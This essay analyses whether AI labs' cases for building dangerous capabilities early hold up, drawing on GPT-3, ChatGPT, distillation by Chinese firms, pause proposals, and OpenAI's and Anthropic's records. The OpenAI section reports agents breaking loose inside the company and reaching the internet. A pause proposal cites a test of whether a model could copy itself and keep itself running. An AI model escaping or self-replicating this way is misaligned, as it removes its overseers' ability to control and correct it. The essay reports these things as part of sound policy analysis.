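In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, but kept the model private. The paper showed that making a model much larger made it much more capable, and rivals could act on that without using GPT-3. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within 7 months. Nobody published a model as good as GPT-3 until Meta did in May 2022, 23 months after the paper.

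One study's rough estimate is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months. A safety researcher at DeepMind recalled that the Gopher team had started scaling up before GPT-3 appeared, and that GPT-3 gave them an extra push. Most of the excitement came some weeks after the GPT-3 paper, when people with early access began posting examples of what the model could do. So even a release to a few users can spread news of a capability further than a technical paper does.

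### What ChatGPT set off

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, much of the technology behind it was already available. Software developers could pay to use closely related models, and OpenAI had published the main training method months earlier. The new part was a free chat page that anybody could use. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, which they thought made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

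Google reacted within weeks. According to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, the New York Times reported at the time that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved several teams onto AI. Google also created a "green lane" to speed up safety and ethics reviews of its products. In February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, added a chatbot to its search engine, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, taunted Google about making it "dance". Asked about this later that year, Pichai called it "part of the game" (Pastis 2023, in Fortune).

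Investment and new companies followed. Microsoft agreed in January 2023 to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon agreed that September to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Mistral in France, xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and StepFun in China all started in 2023. By 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot were making some of the open models closest in capability to the best American models.

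Google later put pressure on OpenAI in turn. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT on important benchmarks, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and moved resources away from planned products to respond.

### How much would have happened anyway?

Google was already building a chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2025 that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own "maybe a few months down the line", as NDTV reported. He has some reason to play down how far behind Google was. But he also said the product still had a lot of issues and releasing it then would have been risky. If his account is right, ChatGPT gave OpenAI a lead of only a few months over Google, and put pressure on Google to release a system before its managers thought it was ready.

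Some of the other newcomers were also entering the field before ChatGPT appeared. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that had already bought thousands of Nvidia chips by then. MiniMax and Z.ai, two more of China's leading developers, were founded before ChatGPT's release. But it seems less likely that xAI, Mistral, Moonshot and StepFun would all have started within a few months of one another if nobody had just shown how many people wanted such a product.

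In early 2023, Paul Christiano and a critic debated how much ChatGPT's release had sped up AI development on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The critic thought the release had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, or 2 to 5 percent of the year's total. Neither had measured the speedup. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later without the release, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because they expected more of the new money to go straight into building AGI.

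Even 16 weeks is not very long, but the critic was at least as worried about the number of companies, and expected regulation to be much harder once both Google and Microsoft were fully committed. One reader replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors. The new companies matter more to the sixth premise than the weeks do, because a company that joins the race usually stays for the next capability too.

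ChatGPT also had benefits, because it made governments pay attention to AI. Within a year, Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and seven American companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, none of which limited how fast anyone could build AI.

### Holding back, then leading

Anthropic also had a chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out, but did not release it until March 2023. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, discusses such choices in a brief on costly signals, which are actions that prove an intention because the actor gives something up. By waiting until another company had a similar product, Anthropic gave up early attention and revenue to avoid starting a rush, but OpenAI started one anyway. One commenter gave about 30 percent odds that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about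 a demonstration of Claude. This is speculation, but it illustrates how hard it is to keep a working system from influencing rivals once outsiders have seen it.

By 2026 Anthropic was a leader itself. Amodei wrote in his November essay that the leading company can do most to spread good safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He called this "a real tension". He added that Anthropic had made many mistakes over six years, but that its record supported its strategy overall because it had several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission.

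The admission is somewhat more credible because it goes against his company's interests. But he gave no estimate of the acceleration, and without one nobody can check whether the safety practices that other companies copied were worth it. He also wrote that a company that isn't in the lead can still set an example, though a less powerful one. A company in second place would presumably accelerate the field less, so his argument for leading depends on how much the company's influence and its acceleration of the field would each shrink if it dropped back.

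### Christiano's defence and a reply

Christiano had a personal stake in the argument over ChatGPT because he had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He meant it as a first step towards harder alignment methods, but it also made models more useful and became part of ChatGPT's training.

He defended the work on two main grounds. The first was that others would soon have done it, which its importance to business made more certain every year. He guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The second was that avoiding RLHF would have left an overhang, since people would have underestimated the models for longer and then sped up abruptly when they found out. He would rather reach the dangerous stage with training runs that already cost $10 billion than with $1 billion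 runs that could quickly grow. He also expected most of the effective safety work to happen on systems close to being dangerous, so time lost before then mattered less to him.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects both grounds. It argues that few researchers work at the cutting edge, so an idea that looks obvious to one of them may go untried by anyone else for years. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years, hardly anyone outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew about this. Once it became widely known, labs began training models to do it, and the models got much better. The reply adds that if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration because others would cause it anyway, the accelerations would add up.

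The reply on overhangs is that no one can separate using up an existing capability from discovering a new one. Getting more out of current models also gives developers more to build into future ones, and nobody knows in advance which combination will be dangerous.

It also argues that small advances compound, but its critics had the stronger argument on this point. If capability grows exponentially, an advance equal to three months of the whole field's work brings every later level forward by exactly three months. An early advance does more damage only if it also raises the growth rate. For example, if the growth rate rises by a tenth, a level that was ten years away arrives about 11 months sooner.

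The dispute therefore depends on whether an advance attracts people and money that would otherwise have stayed away. One commenter argued that using up an overhang is clearly good only if somebody is almost certain to use it up anyway, and if doing so early does not lead anyone to spend more or discover more. Publishing RLHF in a research paper may have come close to meeting the second condition, but releasing ChatGPT did not, as the investment of 2023 shows. Christiano thought the chat page and free access mattered far more than the training method, and accepted that one could reasonably call the release a very destructive decision. His defence supports early research fairly well, but gives little support to early general release.

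### Copying through an ordinary account

Once customers can use a model, rivals can distil it by training their own models on its answers. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen further. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports this case, which Reuters found in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer said the method is attractive because the team pays for a difficult answer once and can use it in training repeatedly.

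In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said the companies had used fraudulent accounts and a grey market of resellers to hide their identities. They also said DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost excluded data it had acquired this way. CyberScoop quotes their central claim, that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies' only claim about the Chinese government was that it was likely aware of the practice. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

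Much of the public evidence comes from the American developers. Anthropic says four of the companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to it within a day, so a new release can start helping a rival almost immediately.

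People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. In November, AsiaOne's story quoted an American official who said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, and said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. All of them have an interest in the answer, since the first view supports tighter restrictions and the second credits Chinese engineers.

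The timing fits either view. On an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, China's best model was about 26 points behind America's in September 2023 and about 3 points behind in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's organised campaigns are supposed to have begun. But the gap had grown to about 9 points by November 2025, a year in which several of the alleged campaigns took place. SCSP itself warns that benchmarks cannot distinguish homegrown progress from progress made through distillation.

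Distillation cannot copy everything a leading model can do, and the Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too heavily would have to wait for others to make breakthroughs.

This makes the dispute important for anyone thinking of slowing down. On LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the useful question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed, rather than how large it is now. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, people and data from what those developers get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. If the American official is right, much of China's progress depends on American releases, so an American slowdown would slow China too. Officials who blame distillation for the narrowing gap therefore have less reason to fear that China would race ahead during an American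 pause.

### When the gain outweighs the loss

How acting early affects the few-actor period depends on how much it speeds up rivals compared with the leader. In an example with invented numbers, a leader would normally build a capability 12 months from now, and several rivals would follow 12 months later. The leader hurries and finishes in 6 months.

| Leader's choice and rivals' response | Months before the capability exists | Few-actor months |
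|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps to schedule | 12 | 12 |
| Leader hurries, rivals don't speed up | 6 | 18 |
| Leader hurries, rivals arrive 3 months sooner | 6 | 15 |
| Leader hurries, rivals arrive 6 months sooner | 6 | 12 |
| Leader hurries, rivals arrive 10 months sooner | 6 | 8 |

If rivals don't react, building the system six months early replaces six months of preparation with six more months with the system before rivals arrive. This helps whenever a month with the system is worth more than a month of preparation. If rivals arrive three months sooner in response, the leader gives up six months of preparation for three with the system, so a month with the system has to be worth more than two months of preparation. If they arrive six months sooner, the leader loses half its preparation time and gains no time with the system.

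In the last row, the leader acts six months early and shortens its 12-month lead by four months. It has less time both before and after it builds the system, so acting early improves safety only if the leader gets much more safety work or agreement out of each remaining month. Suppose a month with the system is normally worth two months of earlier preparation. The original schedule is then worth 12 + 2 × 12 = 36 months of preparation. The early schedule leaves six months of preparation, so each of the eight months of lead would have to be worth 3.75 to match that total, nearly twice the usual value. An early agreement on restraint might achieve this, or a smaller overhang that slowed takeoff. Otherwise, acting early reduces safety overall.

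GPT-3 is one of the few cases where anyone has estimated both how much earlier a model arrived and how much it sped up rivals. Judging by trends in computing power and one researcher's impression, it arrived about 11 months earlier than people in the field would have expected (range 5 to 17) and sped up Google and DeepMind by about six months (range 1 to 18). That would give OpenAI about five months of lead from moving early, but the ranges are so wide that it may have gained nothing. OpenAI also kept GPT-3's weights private, and the model drew far less money into the field than ChatGPT did, so other early releases may speed up rivals more.

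## How can a sound case be told from an excuse?

Outsiders can check whether a company that argues for early development behaves as if it believes its argument. This check is useful because a company that wants to build a dangerous system quickly can usually find a reason to, and nobody can fully check the argument itself until the system exists.

### Would it happen without the speaker?

"Someone will build it anyway" is a prediction, so the speaker should be able to say who will build it and roughly when. The prediction should also hold if the speaker stops. If five companies each build a system because the other four will, each is right about the others, but their own decisions together make the prediction true. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing down together. They wrote that every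 company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If such tools would work, the capability is inevitable only until someone builds the tools.

A better question is how much later the capability would arrive if the developer making the case didn't build it. There may be no delay if that developer is far behind the leaders, but the delay could be much longer if it is a leader, because others copy leaders. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies would then have less to distil and steal. A leader that cites its rivals' speed as a reason to build early should therefore say how much of that speed comes from its own work.

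It also matters which alternative the speaker argues against. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes that the United States and China both pause. The opponent keeps answering that China would race ahead, which is an objection to the United States pausing alone. The supporter is willing to discuss whether China might refuse or cheat, but the opponent never addresses that question.

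### Is it the least that would teach the lesson?

Someone who wants to build a dangerous system to learn from it should be able to say what they hope to find out and why they couldn't learn it from a weaker model. If a sealed test would be enough, they don't need to sell access to learn it. OpenAI, for example, found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra without releasing it.

The speaker should also have a plan for using the time gained, with people and computing power already assigned to it. A share of computing power is easier to check than a promise to take safety seriously. The company needs to set that share aside before the system exists, because afterward paying customers will want the same chips.

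People who fear an overhang should also avoid adding to it, whether by ordering as many chips as they can or by opposing limits on chip production during a pause.

### What would make the speaker stop?

Under a conditional pause, a developer agrees in advance to stop if tests show a certain level of danger, and to resume only after showing it can control the danger. One proposal from the 2023 debate would have tested whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. Development would have stopped if the model could do 80 percent of the necessary steps with 80 percent reliability.

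Supporters of a conditional pause thought it better than stopping at once, because researchers would have stronger models to study by the time the pause began. It would also be easier to agree on, since nobody would have to give up anything they are already doing. Advocates of early development want the same benefits, but a conditional pause commits the developer to stopping and does not require anyone to hurry.

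One critic replied that governments need years to set up such a pause, so they would have to start long before any model failed a test. The tests may also not be good enough. Lifland thinks disputes over whether a model is too dangerous are unavoidable given the current state of the science. He would still let governments block models, but he prefers a cap on computing power for AI research, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the danger.

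How cautious the threshold should be depends on whether too much regulation or too little would do more harm. Grace thinks the harm from too much would be tiny by comparison. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. Someone who shares Bostrom's concern for people who will die before a cure for ageing would set the threshold higher, but should still be able to state it.

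Carlsmith says that developing AI safely depends on three abilities: making each new level of capability safe, judging how dangerous the next one is, and holding back when necessary. Progress on making AI safe does not remove the need to hold back, because even if AI systems do most of the safety research, they need time to do it. He objects that people who admit that survival might require restraint, but still reject it, are in effect saying that in those cases "our plan is to die".

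Carlsmith calls his proposal "building the brakes", and it includes a way to resume progress after a halt. Halting all progress, which he calls red-lighting, is relatively simple. Green-lighting, or approving the next step once it is safe enough, is harder because an international body could probably not judge a system without learning the algorithms behind it. Countries may refuse to share those algorithms, and a body that held them all would concentrate power. Badly designed restraint could also cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. Carlsmith is more hopeful about national rules than international ones, though still fairly pessimistic about both.

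A developer can't settle all of this alone, but it can publish which result would make it stop and which would let it resume. The developer is more believable if it has already stopped once when it didn't want to.

### Will the lead be spent on safety?

Staying ahead helps safety only if the leader eventually uses its lead to slow down, and outsiders can't observe in advance whether it will. This was the main dispute after Alexander published *Against SURA* in the autumn of 2026.

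Under Alexander's Plan C, the careful companies pause together on the brink of superintelligence. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points to what happens before and after the pause. In his summary, the companies first widen their lead as far as they can, and after the pause they release their AI "at the last possible moment" before the less careful companies catch up.

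According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks that calling for careful companies to stop alone, and for their employees to resign, would wreck the chances of Plan C, because it might leave only careless people in the lead when it matters. Mowshowitz replies that moderate versions of this pressure would probably help Plan C too, though he is unsure.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) gives an economic reason to agree with Alexander. Monitoring a model during training costs money and delaying a model takes time, so a company can do both only if it has a lead and some market power. Decker argues that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. This explains how a leader could take these precautions but not why it would, since it could use the same lead to launch faster.

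Irving thinks Alexander argued against too weak an opponent. Irving proposes that a leading lab pause alone and resume training if nobody follows. This proposal includes a plan for what happens if the race continues, which Alexander had said his opponents lacked. The lab would decide for itself exactly what counts as stopping, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals, and would work with others to improve the definition later.

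They also disagree about which pause is easier to get. Irving argues that persuading companies to promise to stop if others do is no easier than persuading one to stop now, because a company would have to act on that promise with only ambiguous evidence about what its rivals will do, and companies rarely act on such evidence. His own plan has a similar difficulty, because the lab must eventually judge whether its pause is working. But if the evidence is unclear and nobody makes a decision, Irving's lab stays paused, while a company following Plan C keeps going.

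Irving's plan is also easier to check than Plan C. An evaluator inside the company could see within weeks whether the training runs had stopped. Until it is supposed to pause, a company following Plan C looks the same as one that only wants to win.

In his reply to Buterin, Alexander accepted some risk that the careful companies would fail to pause. Bostrom's rates for safety research give a rough estimate of how high that risk can be before hurrying does more harm than good. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and a rival is certain to launch in year 5, when the risk would be 15.5 percent. A leader that finishes 16 months before the rival can cut the risk to 8.6 percent by holding its system back until year 5, or raise it to 16.6 percent by launching at once. Hurrying lowers the average risk if the leader has more than about a 14 percent chance of holding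 back.

This supports Alexander, since even a company that would probably break its word could reduce the risk by hurrying. But the result depends on how much the leader hurries and how its rivals respond. A leader that finishes five years early has skipped more preparation, so hurrying reduces the risk only if the leader has at least about a 40 percent chance of holding back. If the leader finishes 16 months early and this brings the rival's launch forward by a year, the required chance is 21 percent. If the rival speeds up by the full 16 months, hurrying raises the risk however trustworthy the leader is, because it has no lead left in which to hold back.

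The lead may also be too short to achieve much. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use when the time comes. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The next table applies Bostrom's rates to pauses of these lengths taken once the dangerous system exists.

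| Length of pause | Who might manage it | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | One company, at the upper limit of CA23's estimate | 10% |
| 3 months | One company with an unusually good lead | 26% |
| 6 months | All the leading American companies together | 34% |
| 12 months | The same companies, with a larger lead over China | 43% |

A rival may take longer than these leads to catch up with a company that has stopped, so the real pauses could be longer. But a company pausing alone would probably gain much less than a group pausing together. Plan C therefore depends on the leaders reaching an agreement, and they would have to do so just when each believes it is closest to winning. A company that intends to follow the plan could negotiate that agreement now and publish it.

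### Would the speaker accept it from a rival?

Vitalik's main objection to Plan C is that anyone can argue that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the responsible ones, and that they should therefore build it first. He sees little practical difference between Alexander's careful version of this argument and the openly nationalist one popular with some American technology investors and founders. He takes the point from Alexander's own older essays, which favoured methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, and he argues that racing works equally well for both.

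An outsider can test a company's argument for developing dangerous capabilities early by imagining a competitor making the same argument. If an executive at Anthropic would not accept it from xAI or DeepSeek, the argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than they are, and the executive should provide evidence of that. Such evidence may exist, since companies differ in how carefully they test and monitor their models. But every company that uses the argument will think the differences favour it, and if they all speed up, none gains a lead.

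Alexander answered that he wants an agreement first and objects only to giving up if none is reached. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him comparing this to hating war without asking Ukraine to surrender, and to wanting nuclear disarmament without asking one country to disarm while its enemies keep their bombs. Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to seize power first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

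The comparisons differ in whether joining the race creates the danger. A Ukrainian victory would not destroy Ukraine's allies, but a careful company's superintelligence could kill everyone, including the company's supporters. Alexander's nuclear comparison is closer, though it concerns keeping weapons that already exist, whereas nobody has built superintelligence yet. His comparisons are also a better answer to people who demand that companies stop for good than to Irving, whose lab would resume training if its rivals carried on.

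### Who gains if the argument is wrong?

If building early turns out to be a mistake, the company will still have collected the revenue, while everyone shares the danger. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the basis of a possible market worth $30 trillion. Outsiders have good reason to examine an argument closely when the speaker profits from its conclusion, but the profit doesn't make the argument false.

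Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the theory that companies invented the danger to promote their products, distract people from other harms or get the government to ban smaller competitors. He points to a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Several company leaders had also warned of the same danger before they had companies.

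This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, and some evidence that they are right. It is much weaker evidence that the answer is to build the dangerous system first, because researchers with nothing to sell can agree that AI might kill everyone and still think the companies should stop.

The same check applies to commentators, though it can't establish whether their reasoning is correct. Mechanize, an AI company that was hiring engineers, sponsored Decker's post, although he says his views are independent of it. Carlsmith works for Anthropic and argues for being able to stop companies like it, which counts slightly in his favour because it goes against his employer's commercial interest.

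### OpenAI's record

OpenAI's 2023 statement promised caution near critical moments and a willingness to change its release plans. That July the company made a more specific promise, to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Less than a year later, it dissolved the team responsible after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research teams, and Altman agreed that the company had much more to do. OpenAI's plan for using the time included a numerical commitment, but outsiders could not confirm that the company had kept it.

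OpenAI also said, in the Preparedness Framework it published in December 2023, that it would stop developing a model if the risk remained critical after safeguards. In April 2025 it added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, say publicly that it was relaxing them, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions narrow the exception, but one careless company can still lead OpenAI to lower its standards. If other companies adopt the same exception, each could justify lowering its standards by pointing to another that already had.

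OpenAI's handling of the 2026 agent incidents counts against it on whether others could learn from them. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that agents began breaking loose inside the company in May and reached the internet soon after. By their account, OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and only partly, and METR's investigation in August showed that things were much worse than the first announcements had implied. All three want AI development to stop, so they are not neutral, but METR's findings support them on how serious the incident was. Other companies were running similar tests that summer. If the reason for building early is that everyone can learn from the real system, a two-month delay in disclosure wastes much of the benefit.

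The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and that Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators. Shelving the model shows that a bad result can stop a release, but not that it can stop development.

### Anthropic's record

Amodei says he helped found Anthropic to start a race to the top, in which companies copy one another's safety practices. This differs somewhat from the argument for early development. In his November essay, he denies that a race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He had been working on the risks of AI since 2016, long before Anthropic existed, so that work did not begin as a defense of the company.

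CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company has a different strategy. Anthropic would race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use its lead to work on alignment, and then finish the race and gamble on a pivotal act, a single decisive step that would prevent anyone else from causing a catastrophe with AI. CA23 criticizes this strategy as deeply flawed, but credits Anthropic with having a fairly complete plan, producing models that misbehave less than OpenAI's, and probably improving its competitors' safety practices.

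Some of Anthropic's early decisions fit Amodei's account better. It held back its first chatbot in 2022, and in 2023 it said it generally did not publish work on capabilities, to avoid speeding up the field. But in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's best model on many benchmarks, and by 2026 it was leading.

Anthropic's rule for stopping became weaker over the same years. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised to pause training whenever its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In May 2025 it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. That same month it narrowed its security standard, which no longer had to cover some insiders with access to the company's systems.

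In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not, as Time magazine reported. Under the new policy, it promised a delay only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company argued that stopping while competitors carried on would help nobody. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, which give outsiders more to check. Even so, the change made its restraint depend on its position in the race. If Anthropic were level with its rivals, it could keep going however dangerous its models became.

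By the autumn, both conditions arguably held. In September, Amodei wrote that his company, Anthropic, had tried to put "prudence over profit", but that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and more caution was needed. Anthropic then postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had raised its standards for alignment and security, did not yet meet them, and wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft. No incident had forced the decision. A reader of the post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

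This is the clearest case so far of a leading company giving up part of its lead before anything went wrong. Six weeks is a lot when the nearest rival is a few months behind. It is still far from a halt, and Lifland estimates that it gains only two or three days. Mowshowitz, reviewing Amodei's claim that the company has repeatedly made sacrifices for its principles, finds that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

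Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he did not say there what evidence would convince him. The delayed training run offers a smaller test. Amodei said the delay would last "at least" six weeks, so if the new standards are still unmet in January, outsiders can see whether Anthropic waits longer or starts the run anyway.
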